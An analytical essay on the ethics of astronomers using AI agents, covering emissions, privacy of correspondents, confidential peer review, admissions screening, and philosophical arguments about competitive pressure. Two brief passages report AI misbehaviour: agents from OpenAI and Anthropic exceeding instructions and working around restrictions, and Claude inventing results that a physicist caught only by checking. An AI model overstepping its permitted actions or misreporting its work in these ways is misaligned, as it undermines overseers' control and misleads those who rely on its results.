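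Hausfather estimates that a year of his own AI use emits about 370 kg, roughly half as much as an economy-class round trip between San Francisco and New York. New York to London is about a third farther, so a transatlantic round trip should emit around a tonne per passenger. Contrails and other effects of flying at altitude would add at least another 50%.

| Pattern of use | Electricity per year | Emissions per year | Share of a one-tonne flight |
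|---|---|---|---|
| 20 short chat answers each working day | 1.5 kWh | 0.5 kg | 0.05% |
| Agents on 220 days, at Bahi's daily figure | 473 kWh | 161 kg | 16% |
| Hausfather's use, central estimate | 1,100 kWh | 370 kg | 37% |
| Hausfather's use, upper estimate | 2,200 kWh | 730 kg | 73% |

These figures exclude model training and chip manufacturing, so the true total is higher. They are also based on the average American grid. Hausfather estimates that largely clean electricity would cut his footprint by about 90%, but Anthropic doesn't disclose where its data centers are.

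Knödlseder (2023), in *The carbon footprint of astronomical research infrastructures*, estimates that the average astronomer's work emits about 50 tonnes a year. Building and running telescopes and space missions accounts for 36.6 tonnes of that, give or take 14. The estimate is crude because it converts most costs into emissions with a standard factor per million euros. Even so, 161 kg is about 0.3% of the total, and Hausfather's 370 kg is about 0.7%.

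That comparison makes AI look a little too harmless. The 36.6 tonnes are one astronomer's share of 1.2 million tonnes from the world's observatories, divided among about 30,000 people. If she stopped using telescope data, the telescopes would keep running and almost none of her share would disappear, but if she stopped using her agents, most of the electricity for them would no longer be needed. Travel is a fairer comparison because she can decide not to fly. At Knödlseder's institute in Toulouse, travel made up 16% of the 51.5 tonnes per astronomer in 2019, or about 8 tonnes. Skipping one transatlantic conference would avoid more emissions than using agents at Bahi's rate for six years would produce.

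If all 30,000 astronomers used agents at Bahi's rate, they would emit about 4,800 tonnes a year, a small but not trivial amount. The European Southern Observatory, which operates several of the world's largest telescopes in Chile, planned to cut its operational emissions by up to 4,400 tonnes a year, so universal adoption would roughly cancel that cut.

Agents might also reduce emissions if astronomers used them instead of building new equipment. Knödlseder wants astronomers to build fewer facilities and analyze existing archives more deeply, and agents search old data cheaply. But nobody appears to have given up a telescope for that reason, and astronomers who find more in their archives may ask for better telescopes to follow up on those findings.

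### Data centers

Bahi cites forecasts from the research firm Gartner that the world's data centers will use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, up from 447 in 2025, with AI servers taking 31% of the total. If every astronomer in the world used 473 kWh, they would use 0.014 TWh altogether, about 1/12,000 of the AI servers' use. The one-year increase in data center demand is more than 8,000 times the astronomers' total.

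A calculation in Bahi shows how such small amounts per person can add up. If a billion people each use 24 Wh a day, they draw one gigawatt on average, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Giving each of them ten short chat answers a day would take about a seventh of that output. If they all worked with agents as Bahi's developer does, every day of the year, they would need about 90 reactors. The growth therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary users adopt agents the way the lead professor did.

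Hausfather notes that AI chips do about 150 times as much arithmetic per unit of energy as they did in 2016, but that AI's total electricity use has still risen because people find more uses for computing as it gets cheaper. He thinks the source of the power matters most. Much of the planned capacity in the United States would have its own generators on site, and nearly three-quarters of that generation would burn natural gas.

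Some of the harm from the data centers falls directly on people who live nearby. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, mentions homeowners who blame AI for higher energy bills. The climate damage spreads across the world and over centuries, and mostly affects people who will never hear about the research.

One user's restraint has little effect on any of this. Hausfather writes that careful use by the few heaviest users won't "bend any curves", though he now sends simple jobs to smaller models, which need perhaps a fifth to a seventh of the energy per token. A senior professor has more influence through what he recommends than through his own use. Twenty or so people at Princeton hadn't raised their hands. If the lead professor persuaded them to use agents at Bahi's rate, he added about 3.2 tonnes a year, several times his own emissions.

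Whatever its moral weight, the climate damage from one user is small enough to price. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm. At that rate, the astronomer in the calculation does about $31 of harm a year and Hausfather about $70. If agents save the astronomer even one working day a year, her time is worth more than the harm, although the people harmed are not compensated. So the benefit argument is probably right that the gain outweighs the climate harm, even if nobody at the meeting worked it out.

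### The professor's own privacy and other people's

The lead professor can give up his own privacy, but he can't consent for the people who write to him. A senior astrophysicist's inbox probably contains drafts from collaborators, letters about who deserves tenure, papers he has agreed to referee and messages from students explaining why they are behind. The people who wrote these didn't agree to have them shared with an AI company, and most will never know that they were.

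The terms of service that he dismissed determine what happens to those messages. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its personal plans, including people who run Claude Code on them, whether it could train models on their data. It said it would keep the data for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they didn't. Business customers have separate terms. The lead professor paid out of his own pocket, so he probably has a personal plan. If he hasn't read the terms, he can't tell a worried colleague which rules apply to her draft.

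The extent of this harm is largely guesswork. Nobody has reported a leak from the lead professor's accounts, and a model trained on billions of documents may never reproduce a particular email. Leaked research ideas may also do less damage than their owners fear, since Hill and Stein found that a team beaten to publication lost only about a fifth of its citations. The likely harm to most correspondents is close to nothing, but a leaked tenure letter or a student's account of an illness could severely harm a few people in ways that citation counts don't measure.

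Agents add a risk that chatbots didn't have, because they can act on what they read. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents exceeded their instructions, sometimes by working around a restriction. Anthropic called the impact of its cases minimal, but they occurred in the company's own tests and internal work, and at least one took about two months to discover. A professor whose agent sorts his mail overnight is less likely than an AI company to notice that it has opened the wrong folder or answered a message.

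Restraint works better against privacy loss than against job displacement or climate impact. The lead professor could prevent leaks through his own inbox by keeping his agents out of it. But an email sent to ten people could still leak if any one of them gave an agent access to their inbox.

### Confidential proposals and papers

Explicit rules cover some of this material. In December 2023, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American ground-based astronomy, told its reviewers not to upload any content from proposals to unapproved AI tools, warning that it can no longer protect such information once it gets out. The National Institutes of Health had gone further that June and banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyze applications or write critiques. The publisher of *Nature* and *Nature Astronomy* asks referees not to upload manuscripts to generative AI tools.

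Sokol reports that astrophysicists let agents do a first read of their peers' proposals. This may therefore break a rule, depending on who runs the review and which tool the reviewers use. Confidentiality is less of a problem if an observatory runs a private model on its own computers, but using a personal subscription exposes the applicant's idea, which the rules were written to prevent. The applicant gets at best a slightly faster review.

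All of these rules are written for a reviewer who chooses to upload a document. But an agent with standing access to the lead professor's inbox can open a manuscript from a journal before he does. He might break the rule without making any decision about that paper, and he might never find out. Funders could cover this case by telling reviewers to keep confidential material out of any account that an agent can read, though they would have no easy way to check compliance.

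### Applicants for graduate study

The lead professor's use of AI to screen applicants affects people with even less power to object. An application contains grades, a personal essay and letters from teachers who expected only the admissions committee to read them. Even if the professor asks for permission to use AI, applicants who want a place can hardly refuse. American law gives them little help, since the main federal statute on student records protects people only once they attend the university, which most applicants never do.

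Automating the reading of applications is tempting because applicant numbers have grown faster than places, and because professors who are tired from reading hundreds of essays also make mistakes. Levesque reports that from 2018 to 2023 the number of applicants to astronomy programs grew by 62% on average, while the number of first-year students grew by 18%. The number of applicants per place therefore rose by about 37%, before the funding cuts made places scarcer.

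The essayist reports that the lead professor found AI screening faster, more accurate and more reliable than anything he had done before. He could judge the speed, but he couldn't yet know much about the accuracy, because it takes years to learn whether someone becomes a good scientist. Even students he had chosen with AI a year earlier would have been in their first year. He may have meant only that he agreed with the results. He could have tested the system by giving it the files of people who applied ten years ago, with their names removed, and comparing its ranking with what they went on to do, though those people might also reasonably want a say in how their files are used.

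If the screening is more accurate, strong applicants whom a hurried reader would have missed stand to gain. This is the only case in which the people who lose privacy might share in the advantage, and an equal number of other applicants lose the places they would have had. Applicants as a whole gain only if the professor uses the time he saves to read the remaining files more carefully.

As a simpler way to reduce the workload, the astronomers' working group that Levesque chairs is preparing to recommend shorter applications, with a two-page CV, one 1,500-word essay and two 500-word letters. A committee could read each one in about fifteen minutes, without sending it to anyone else.

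## Whether competition justifies setting a harm aside

An astronomer who says she would fall behind without AI has explained how going without it would hurt her, but not yet why she may ignore the harm to other people. She might mean that using AI is the right choice in her circumstances, which would be a justification, or that it is wrong but she deserves little blame for it, which would be an excuse.

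### Justification and excuse

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin made the distinction between justifying an act and excusing it famous in *A Plea for Excuses* (1961). Someone who justifies an act denies that it was wrong, while someone who excuses it denies being fully responsible for it. A woman who breaks a car window to free a trapped child has a justification, but if she breaks it because she slipped on ice, she has an excuse.

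Justifications and excuses both differ from mere protection against punishment. Baron points out in *Excuses, Excuses* that diplomatic immunity doesn't clear anyone of blame. Similarly, a professor whose tenure protects him from dismissal for using AI still needs a justification or an excuse for any harm he does with it.

Competitive pressure alone is at most an excuse. Rafael Martínez-Galarza told Sokol that he would find it more rewarding to spend months solving a problem with a person than minutes with a chatbot, but he admitted that pressure to be more productive might push him toward an LLM. Most people would understand if he gave in, and would forgive a postdoctoral researcher whose contract ends next summer even more readily. The lead professor has a weaker excuse because he could safely publish less.

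An excuse also gives nobody else a reason to do the same thing. Someone who gave in to pressure can ask her colleagues for understanding, but she can't recommend her choice to them because she was pressured into it. If the message at Princeton was to embrace AI, as *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* concludes, it needed a justification rather than an excuse.

Competitive pressure can still be part of a justification. Losing a career is serious, and few people think anyone has to give one up to spare strangers a trivial harm. Whether the pressure justifies a harm depends on how large the harm is and whether the researcher has to cause it to keep up. A researcher who justifies the harm this way is weighing it rather than setting it aside.

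### George and the keener rival

The replaceability argument is an attempt to avoid weighing the harm against the researcher's career. If someone else would cause the same harm anyway, she prevents nothing by abstaining, so she seems to have nothing to weigh.

The best-known test of this argument comes from *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defends the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences, and Bernard Williams attacks it. In Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, a shortened version of his half, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George refuses because he opposes chemical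 warfare. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will go to a contemporary of George's who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, because his family would gain and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams disagrees. He argues that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that George's opposition to these weapons is part of what his life is about. If George has to drop that opposition whenever other people's plans change the calculation, his actions no longer come from his own convictions. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity.

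Williams also describes an army captain who will kill twenty captives unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Williams suspects that the utilitarian is right here and Jim should shoot. But he writes that if Jim refused and the captain said "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". Researchers who say that their rivals leave them no choice about AI are exaggerating in a similar way, because they can still refuse to use it, though competition puts them at a greater disadvantage if they do.

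Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, takes the argument more seriously. He says that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences, as he does, will find it very hard to rebut. Warburton's anthology *Philosophy* (2005) includes Glover's reply to Williams. Glover names the opposing view after the Russian dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come into the world, but not through him. Glover objects that people who live by this principle avoid doing wrong themselves, but others will probably suffer as a result. He says we often admire such people and too easily conclude that they acted rightly. A student who refuses on principle to use AI may likewise deserve admiration but be mistaken.

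Even if Glover is right about George, the argument that someone else will do it anyway applies poorly to AI. The laboratory has one job to fill, so if George turns it down, another chemist does the work. AI subscriptions are not limited in that way. When an astronomer stops using her agents, her rival doesn't use her share of the electricity, because he already has agents of his own. (If an AI company is short of chips, another customer may take up the capacity she frees, but only while the shortage lasts.) And if she doesn't upload the letters in her inbox, nobody else will, unless one of the people who wrote or received them does. Her rival might take her job, but most of the harm she avoids would not be done by someone else.

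A better version of the argument concerns what each candidate would do in the job. Suppose her rival would delegate everything to agents, train no students and let software read his colleagues' confidential letters. By using AI in moderation, she might win the post and do less harm in it than he would, much as George would slow down the weapons research. This justifies using only as much AI as she needs to win the post, and only if she then behaves better than her rival would have.

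Her example may also influence other people. Williams dismisses this effect for George, who is too obscure to set a precedent, and says that it depends on how public the act is and on the person's status. The lead professor had high status and an audience of about thirty. Glover describes "spirals", in which acts that seem to change nothing have growing effects. Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) give the example of a political party that loses votes because people think it always loses. AI may spread through astronomy in a similar way. Every new user leaves the remaining abstainers further behind, so someone who cites competitive pressure as a reason to adopt AI also adds to that pressure. In the contest for one post, the first adopter reduced her rivals' combined chances by as much as she raised her own.

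### Harms made of tiny contributions

A researcher who accepts that her own emissions would not happen without her can still say that they are too small to matter. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gives the best-known defense of this position in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He considered the moral principles that might require individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions and concluded that none of them does. His example is someone who drives a gas-guzzling SUV just for fun. According to the College of Charleston's outline of the paper, he thinks it is morally better not to drive wastefully, and that people might be justified in publicly condemning those who do. He denies only that the driver is obligated to stop. If he is right, an astronomer who uses a research agent is in an even stronger position, because she has a better reason than fun.

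His argument depends on what counts as causing a harm. *Climate change and individual responsibility* (Blog of the APA, 2016) gives the example of a flood that injures someone thirty-five years from now. On a common view, one person's emissions cause the injury only if they are both necessary and sufficient for it. They are neither, because the flood would have happened without them and they could not have produced it alone.

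In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) shows why this test is too strict. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway, yet both have plainly acted wrongly. Parfit concludes that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

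Glover had already made a related point about very small harms. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a hundred beans on their plate. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover thinks each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, a hundred beans, just as if he had emptied a single plate.

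Parfit's version has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. At first, each torturer turned the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once on every machine. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before, provided he knows what the group is doing.

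AI users resemble the torturers in one respect, because they know that their emissions do damage only in combination with everyone else's. But the torturers produce only pain, so Parfit's example shows that tiny harms count but doesn't show whether a benefit could outweigh them. Climate harm is straightforward to count, and the damage from one astronomer's agents comes to roughly $31 a year. That estimate depends on each tonne of carbon dioxide doing some harm.

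AI companies, however, build each data center to serve many users. Suppose a company builds another for every ten million heavy users. One more user will almost certainly change nothing, but she has about a one-in-ten-million chance of prompting the company to build. Parfit warns against ignoring such chances when the stakes are high. He argues that a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding an American presidential election can justify the trouble of voting, because the result affects everyone in the country. By the same reasoning, the user's chance of causing a whole data center is equivalent to causing her share of one.

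That calculation assumes that the company responds to demand. If it has already committed to ten years of construction, one user's chance of changing the plan may be far smaller than her share. Mark Budolfson, a philosopher then at Princeton University, argues against Glover and Parfit that nobody has to make a sacrifice that achieves nothing. This seems right, and it is the best defense of a researcher who can't do without AI, but it applies only if the sacrifice would do nothing to reduce the particular harm. Giving up agents reduces the electricity they use even if no company cancels a building.

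### Doping and invented data

Few people would accept the same reasoning from athletes or scientists as a defense of cheating. A cyclist who refuses drugs in a race full of dopers will probably lose. His refusal won't clean up the sport, and his team may replace him with someone willing to dope. A biologist who reports only what she measured may lose her grant to rivals who invent their data.

Lance Armstrong, who lost his seven Tour de France titles for doping, came close to justifying it in a 2013 television interview. He said he had not seen it as cheating at the time because he thought he was on a level playing field. Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who invented data for dozens of papers, offered an excuse instead. He said in 2011 that he had failed as a scientist and had not withstood the pressure to publish. An excuse is easier to accept than a justification, but Stapel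 still lost his job.

Using AI differs from both cases, most obviously because it usually breaks no rule. A doped cyclist deceives rivals who agreed to race clean and gains an advantage over those who kept their word. An astronomer who writes her code with an agent exploits no such agreement. But this defense fails wherever a rule exists. If she uploads a confidential proposal against the funder's instructions, or hides her use of AI from a journal that requires disclosure, she is cheating as the cyclist did. The lack of a rule may also mean only that nobody has had time to write one, and a practice can do harm before it is banned, as drugs did to athletes' health.

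A more important difference is the value of the output. Spectators care mainly about who wins, so if every cyclist dopes and rides a little faster, the public gains almost nothing and the riders risk their health. A fabricated result is worse than no result because other scientists may rely on it. But a correct calculation is equally useful to its readers whether an agent did it or a physicist did it by hand.

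This defense depends on the calculation being correct. Claude invented results while working for Matthew Schwartz, who caught them because he was checking. An author who had stopped checking could have published them without meaning to deceive anyone. She would have a better excuse than Stapel, but her readers would be just as misled, so competition is no better a reason for skipping the checks than for inventing the data.

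The harms of AI are also more diffuse than those of doping. A clean rider who finishes fourth behind three dopers knows what he lost and who took it, whereas a family whose house floods in 2060 can't name the astronomer whose agents contributed. This probably explains why AI use arouses less anger, but it doesn't make the harm less serious, since the torturers' victims couldn't have said which button hurt them either. And some of the harms do fall on identifiable people, such as a student who doesn't get a project because an agent did it or a colleague whose letter leaks.

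### The best case for adopting AI

A careful adopter can make a strong case. Her agents do a few tens of dollars' worth of climate damage a year, and she could give more than that to a project that cuts emissions. She gets correct results sooner, and other astronomers build on them. Taxpayers fund her work and deserve good value. Even Hogg, who opposes letting the models take over, writes that if they can do something important efficiently, "it is not obvious that we can just ignore that". If she refused to use agents, she would give up her career and achieve almost nothing for the people she was worried about. Her refusal wouldn't restore anyone's research grant or stop AI companies from growing, and someone less careful might get her job.

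This case succeeds for harm to the climate. Someone who agrees with Parfit that every small harm counts can count this one and still conclude that her career outweighs it.

The claim that faster discovery benefits others is weaker, partly because others might have produced the benefit anyway, just as they might have caused the harm. Parfit imagines someone who can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and who knows that a bystander will save the life if she doesn't. She should save the arm, because the life doesn't depend on her. Similarly, an astronomer who beats two other teams to the same measurement by a month has given the world the result a month early. If she discounts a harm because others would have caused it, she can't also take full credit for a discovery that others would have made. Alyssa Goodman's map of a galaxy's spiral arms may be an exception, since her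 group had been stuck for years.

The benefit also has to be large enough to make up for what other people lose. Hogg thinks that in a science with no practical use, short-term results are "definitely and absolutely less important than its people". He allows that long-term achievements such as the theory of gravity might matter as much as people, and that the question is more debatable for a science that can cure diseases. He rejects utilitarianism, but a utilitarian would often reach a similar conclusion about astronomy, because little of it is urgent. Publishing an ordinary paper three months early would rarely make up for a student's lost year of training.

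The argument from competitiveness justifies using AI, but not every way of using it. If a researcher may cause some harm because she would otherwise fall behind, that reason does not excuse harm she could avoid without falling behind.

### What adopters still owe

Most of the lead professor's advantage comes from work that doesn't require agents to have access to his email, so competition gives him very little reason to allow it. He should keep agents away from other people's messages, ask coauthors before sharing their drafts, and read the terms of service.

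Disclosure is harder because it can put an honest author at a disadvantage. A referee who dislikes AI may mark down a paper that admits to using it and pass one that hides it. But an author who hides AI use because others do is reasoning the way a fabricator does, and the harm falls on everyone who relies on the literature. Hogg notes that no astronomer can check everything she depends on, so she has to trust most of it. He also argues that an LLM can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for its work. The people who sign the paper have to answer for all of it, and readers need to know which parts an agent did to decide what to check. Concealment is already wasting editors' time. Ethan Vishniac told Sokol that his journals have traditionally sent every author personal feedback, and that some of the correspondence is now so "weird" that he suspects he is writing to agents.

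Professors also owe something to their students. Hogg dislikes hearing that an LLM does a task "better than a graduate student". He considers a charitable reading, that this is like saying a calculator does long division better than a seventh grader. Nobody minds that comparison, because seventh graders rarely need to do long division once they have learned the idea. But doctoral students do need to write code, read papers and plot results. A professor can use agents for her own research and still keep some projects for students to do slowly. If she expects them to work at the speed of AI, she should pay for the AI. *The Forbidden Fruit Has Already Been Bitten* calls the price of the lead professor's subscriptions a barrier for a graduate student.

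The necessity argument most directly implies a duty to support common rules. A researcher who uses AI only because her rivals do should welcome limits that bind them too, and she can argue for such limits without falling behind. Parfit holds that someone who has done the best she can alone may still have fallen short if she belongs to a group that could do better by acting together and she could have persuaded it to. A postdoctoral researcher can persuade very few people, but a senior professor who can call thirty colleagues to a meeting could ask them to read fewer papers per candidate when they hire, or to keep confidential letters away from agents. The essayist mentions no such proposal at Princeton.

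## What the reasoning shows about pressure on elite researchers

Permanent professors at the Institute for Advanced Study have about as much protection from competition as any scientists do. The Institute calls itself "free of external pressures and academic restraints", and it explains in a job advertisement for a mason that donations and endowment income let its faculty and visiting researchers choose freely what to study. It awards no degrees, so its professors have no courses they must teach. Apart from their own research, the astrophysicists' main duty is to mentor postdoctoral researchers, according to the summary of an old National Science Foundation grant on Grantome. The claim that researchers must adopt AI or fall behind is therefore harder to explain at the Institute than it would be at almost any university.

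Those descriptions are partly advertising. The same grant paid part of the cost of seven postdoctoral fellows for five years, so the Institute sought federal money despite its endowment. Most people at the meeting were probably not permanent professors at the Institute. The Institute says its School of Natural Sciences, which includes astrophysics, has seven permanent faculty and about fifty postdoctoral researchers. Even if all seven had come, they would have made up less than a quarter of the room. Professors from the Institute's other schools or from Princeton University may also have come, so people who weren't there can't tell how many attendees had secure jobs.

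It is unclear even what post the lead professor held. He used AI to screen applicants for graduate study, which is odd because the institute has no graduate program. He may have held a post at a university or been helping one with admissions, or the essayist may have confused doctoral places with postdoctoral fellowships. But he was a senior professor and very probably had a permanent job somewhere, so his attitude still needs explaining.

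The Institute typically appoints postdoctoral researchers for three years, or five for a few of exceptional promise. Applications close in mid-November for positions starting the following autumn. If other employers keep a similar calendar, someone who arrives in September on a three-year appointment has about 26 months to do the work that will support her next applications.

### Why a secure professor might feel hurried

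Tenure protects a professor's salary, but he can still lose a discovery or a prize to someone faster. The Institute cites 37 Nobel laureates and 49 of the 68 Fields medalists among its past and present researchers, even in an advertisement for a mason. A prize is purely an advantage in rank over other researchers. Hill and Stein found that losing a race harms veterans less than novices, but even the smaller loss may bother someone who cares about his standing.

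The meeting is evidence against this explanation. Someone who hopes to beat his rivals with a better tool has a reason to keep quiet about it, but the lead professor told about thirty colleagues how he worked, which gave away part of any lead he had. The audience included Kipping, who had come from Columbia, so the professor was not just helping his own institution compete with others.

Elite institutions may also select people who compete out of habit. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Astrophysics Group*, the main criterion for appointing members is the "originality, impact, and promise" of their research. A permanent professor has usually won a doctoral place, a fellowship or two and several jobs, each against strong candidates. Someone who has won that often might hurry even on a problem that nobody else is studying. Comparing how fast people work before and after they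 get a permanent post would help to test this, because people who hurry only to get a job should slow down once they have one.

Selection can't explain everything, because some very successful physicists don't use LLMs at all. Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) reports that Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, has never typed anything into Claude or ChatGPT. One of her objections is that companies trained the models on other people's writing without properly crediting it. She welcomes some other uses of AI, and calls its help in adjusting a particle physics experiment a "godsend". She has kept the respect of her field, since she is leading the American Physical Society's effort to write a policy statement on AI, but a postdoctoral researcher who abstained could not count on the same treatment.

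A third possibility is that senior researchers are speaking for junior ones. The School of Natural Sciences has roughly seven postdoctoral researchers for every professor, so a conscientious mentor there spends a lot of time thinking about other people's job prospects. He might sincerely tell them to learn the new tools or fall behind, although he has nothing to fear himself. But the lead professor's reported answers were about his own gains, which weakens this explanation. Kipping's remark that he would probably not work with a student who refused to use AI is closer to a mentor's view. It also shows how a mentor can create the pressure he warns about, because a student who hears it has a new reason to use AI, regardless of what rival students do.

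Or the professor may simply have liked the tools. He persisted through hours of shouting at the models and paid for them himself, as an enthusiast would. If so, he adopted competition later as a respectable reason for something he already wanted to do. "We have to keep up" is easier to tell skeptical colleagues than "I enjoy this", and it lets the speaker skip the argument over harms, since people get little blame for what they are forced to do. The simplest test would be to ask whether he would give up his agents if every rival did the same. Someone under pressure should be relieved by the offer, while an enthusiast would turn it down.

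Finally, the people at the meeting may have agreed less than they seemed to. In what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, many people in a group privately doubt something but go along with it because each takes the others' silence for agreement. Suppose ten of the thirty people at Princeton disagreed with the lead professor, and each had a one-in-ten chance of saying so in front of a senior colleague. The chance that none of them would speak is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty dissenters it is still 12%. The real chance of silence is higher, because people also wait for someone else to speak first. A quick secret ballot before and after the talk would have shown how many people agreed.

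These explanations lead to different expectations about who feels the pressure and what would relieve it.

| Main cause | Who should feel the most pressure | What should relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition for discoveries and prizes | Professors in crowded fields | Rivals slowing down too |
| Selection of competitive people | Elite researchers, even those without rivals | Very little, once they have the job |
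| Concern for postdoctoral researchers | Mentors whose postdocs will soon need jobs | Longer contracts, or hiring that ignores the number of papers |
| Enthusiasm for the tools | Nobody, because people adopt them by choice | Nothing needs relieving |
| Silence in the room | Fewer people than it appears | Anonymous answers |

More than one of them can be true of the same person. A professor might adopt agents because he enjoys using them, then notice that he is ahead and start to worry about losing his lead.

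### What researchers have said about pressure

Natalie Hogg, a postdoctoral researcher, gives the clearest description of competitive pressure in her essay on agentic research. She writes that she used to be a vocal supporter of what David Hogg calls "ban-and-punish". Around the start of 2026, within weeks of the Princeton meeting, she took a job in a Cambridge research group whose members let agents read files and run code on their computers. She began using LLMs daily. She was impressed and curious, but she also felt peer pressure and thought she ought to use agents "so as not to fall behind my peers".

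Her account is unusually good evidence because she describes the pressure while arguing against giving in to it, so she had little reason to invent it as an excuse. It also shows that motives can be mixed, since even she can't easily say how much of her decision came from curiosity and how much from fear. The pressure came from her own group as well as the job market, because she changed her habits only when she moved to a place where everyone else had changed theirs.

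Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, who compared AI to a wave that drowns people who don't surf it, is also a postdoctoral researcher. He told Sokol that he and his colleagues had "all collectively" realized that the tools were about to take over. Rafael Martínez-Galarza, who admitted that outside pressure might sway him too, is more senior. He said he was in a "sweet spot" because he had learned to code and supervise students before AI arrived and could use the tools without trusting them blindly. So he feels some of the same pressure as his juniors but risks less by giving in to it.

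The best-known theorists talk about AI differently, in ways that fit enthusiasm better than pressure. Juan Maldacena, a permanent professor at the Institute, acknowledged help from OpenAI's models in two papers this year. He told Kagan-Kans that he uses AI to search the literature and to calculate. Andreas Karch keeps agents running almost 24 hours a day and said, "I always have it do something." Trotta's colleague at a "world-leading institution" enthused over a drink at the end of a conference about suddenly being able to do three months' work in a day.

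Junior researchers therefore tend to talk about being left behind and senior ones about what they can now do, with Martínez-Galarza as an exception. That supports the view that the job market produces most of the pressure and that secure professors adopt AI because they like it. But the sample is poor, because journalists chose most of these people, often because they had something vivid to say. A famous physicist may also be less willing than a postdoctoral researcher to tell a reporter that he worries about his rivals.

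Some of the pressure comes from companies. Natalie Hogg blames technology firms for a "narrative of inevitability" and complains that they sell agents to academics as a way to outdo a colleague who can't afford the latest model. When Sokol visited the Center for Astrophysics, Nvidia representatives were there looking for scientists with problems to run on the chipmaker's hardware. A free subscription like the one OpenAI gives Karch is more of a temptation than a threat, but each famous user makes the tools look more necessary to everyone else.

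The argument at the Flatiron Institute was much more heated than the one Kipping described. The Flatiron is also privately funded, and one of its groups built the paper-writing system Denario. David Hogg, who works there part of the time, told Sokol that the "Flatiron fell apart" after he posted his paper on why people do astrophysics. Colleagues who had expected AI to bring major changes within years began to talk about changes within weeks. According to Hogg, they were frightened by how soon AI would change their work. This fear is different from the fear of losing to a rival laboratory, and secure funding does not relieve it, because a professor can keep his salary and still lose the work he loved.

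About a hundred people emailed Hogg within a few days, and many thanked him for moving the discussion from coffee shops into the literature. Many astronomers evidently had opinions about AI that they weren't publishing. When Sokol went from office to office at the Center for Astrophysics and offered graduate students anonymity, only one came forward. If students there won't talk to a journalist even anonymously, the silence of junior people in a room full of senior colleagues is very weak evidence of what they think.

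### What surveys have asked

Most surveys ask researchers whether they use AI, which is a poor guide to whether they feel they have to. The American Astronomical Society surveyed nearly five hundred astronomers in 2024, before agents were in common use. In *AI Reaches for the Stars* (2026), Offner, an astronomer at the University of Texas at Austin, reports that 48% had used AI for programming and 33% as a writing assistant. Offner also cites a 2024 survey in which 78% of astronomers were somewhat or very concerned about using AI to write scientific papers, and 50% about using it to analyze data.

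If both sets of figures come from the same people, as seems likely, at least 11% of the astronomers had used AI for writing while worrying about its use in writing papers, because 33% and 78% add up to 111%. Those people might have felt pressured to use it. They might equally have thought it harmless to polish a paragraph with AI but objected to having it write a whole paper.

Other surveys from before agents spread found similar levels of use. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, by Chugunova and colleagues, reports a June 2024 survey of 6,215 researchers at Germany's Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, 44% of whom had used AI tools at least a few times. Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat surveyed astronomers who use the European Southern Observatory's telescopes and received 827 replies. Between 20% and 30% of respondents used LLMs to prepare proposals for telescope time, and about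 3% used them to review other people's.

Telescope proposals are a useful test of the competitive explanation because telescope time is fixed, so one applicant's gain is another's loss. If fear of losing drove astronomers to use AI, they should have used it most for proposals. But they were more likely to have used it for programming, where one person's good result doesn't directly take anything from anyone else. The comparison is rough, since the two surveys reached different astronomers and asked different questions. The difference could also be explained by LLMs being better at code than at proposals.

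Age and rank seem to affect how researchers engage with AI. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) describes a survey of more than 1,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature and TBI Communications, in which early-career researchers were the most engaged with AI and senior academics were more cautious. Pressure from the job market would produce this pattern, but so would younger people's greater ease with new software. The lead professor was not a typical senior academic.

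*Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers who had published in sociology journals. Respondents said that AI saved them time and made them curious, but, contrary to what the necessity argument would suggest, they did not feel strong pressure from their institutions or their field to adopt it. Sociology rewards fast code less than astrophysics does, and the survey came before the improvements of 2026, so a similar survey of astrophysicists now might well find more pressure. Still, the sociology survey shows that many academics took up AI without feeling forced to.

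In *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, Hagen (2026) asks mathematicians what they think about AI and where they stand in the research community and the economy, to find out how their opinions depend on their jobs. Hagen, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, says the questionnaire isn't rigorous and isn't meant to be. The answers could show whether people on short contracts reason differently from professors, but Hagen publishes all of them, so they can't reveal opinions that people won't share openly.

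### Three arguments against going along

Trotta opposes the arms race because he thinks academia exists to advance knowledge for humans, educate young people, and improve our understanding of our place in the world. If he is right, scientists can win the race to produce results and still defeat the purpose of their work. He quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan, who expects that AI agents will eventually write all the papers and other agents will read and summarize them for people. The literature could then grow very quickly while the humans it was meant for understood no more than before.

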